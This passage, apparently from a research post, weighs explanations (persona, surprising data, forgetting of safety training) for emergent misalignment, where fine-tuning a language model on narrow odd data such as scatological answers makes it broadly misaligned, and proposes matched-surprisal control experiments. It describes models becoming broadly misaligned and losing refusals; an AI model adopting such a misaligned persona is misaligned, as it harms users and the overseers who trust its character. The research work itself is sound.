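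The best evidence against surprise as the sole cause of the misalignment comes from a rewrite of Bostock's data. *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* kept the scatological theme but used mystical language, with answers such as "Doctor, patient, and stool sample are one knowing examining itself." The starting loss was higher, at about 7 nats, so surprise alone should have produced at least as many misaligned answers, but the model gave notably fewer. However, the test was small and informal, and serene language might itself make a model safer.

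According to the forgetting account, further training of any kind weakens the effects of safety training. If this explained emergent misalignment, the misalignment should accompany a loss of refusals, and fine-tuning should not cause it in a model that never had safety training. The evidence fits neither prediction well. The jailbroken models lost their refusals without becoming broadly misaligned, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. Forgetting may still add a little misalignment in every arm, which would explain Evans's 1–2%.

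Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, combine elements of the persona and forgetting accounts. They propose that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent, and they test this by having models answer a moral questionnaire in different roles. If they are right, a misaligned model should be worse at playing any character, whereas under the simpler persona account it should still play characters well when asked and differ mainly in the character it plays by default.

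*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* addresses why the misbehaviour spreads. Models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but the general solution is more stable and more efficient. This would help to explain the breadth of the effect under any of the accounts, but not why scatology would cause it.

The persona account currently fits the results best. Its weakness is that someone can nearly always think of a suitable character after seeing the results. Two readers of Bostock's post proposed opposite mechanisms, one based on the model having learned too little about how assistants normally behave and the other on it having learned this very well. The second reader worried that both sounded plausible.

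### A control that would separate them

The most useful missing control would use answers that are as surprising as the scatological data but suggest a decent character. Researchers could take Bostock's 200 questions and have a model write many correct, kind and unexpected answers to each. For example, asked what a person might find on the pavement, the model could answer "a child's glove that somebody has propped on a railing". The researchers would then measure each answer's surprisal under the starting model and keep those that match the scatological answers in length and average about 6 nats.

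This arm and two others would give the accounts different predictions.

| New arm | Persona | Unfamiliar data | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind answers, loss of about 6 nats | Little misalignment | As much as scatology | As much as scatology |
| Callous answers in predictable words, loss of about 3 nats | More than ordinary answers | About the same as ordinary answers | About the same as ordinary answers |
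| Scatological answers, model without safety training | Misalignment | Misalignment | Little change |

The first row is the most important, but a good result there would be ambiguous, because kind answers might improve a model's character and so hide damage done by the surprise. *Some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, a student project at Harvard, reports preliminary evidence of a similar effect, in which training on well-aligned answers about bioethics improves a model's alignment on environmental policy. The callous arm helps because it tests whether character matters when there is little surprise.

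Another reader of Woodruff's post suggested a variant in which the user explicitly asks for a taste that most people dislike, similar to the teaching arm. An unpopular answer is then helpful, so the persona account predicts less harm. As with flawed code, the request also makes the answer less surprising, so the researchers would again have to match the starting loss.

The researchers should choose a measure of character before training, so that the persona account can't be adjusted afterward to fit any result. They could show people the answers from ten or more datasets, without saying what the study is about, and ask how much they would trust whoever wrote them. If those ratings predicted misalignment better than starting loss did, that would support the persona account, because the result could have gone against it.
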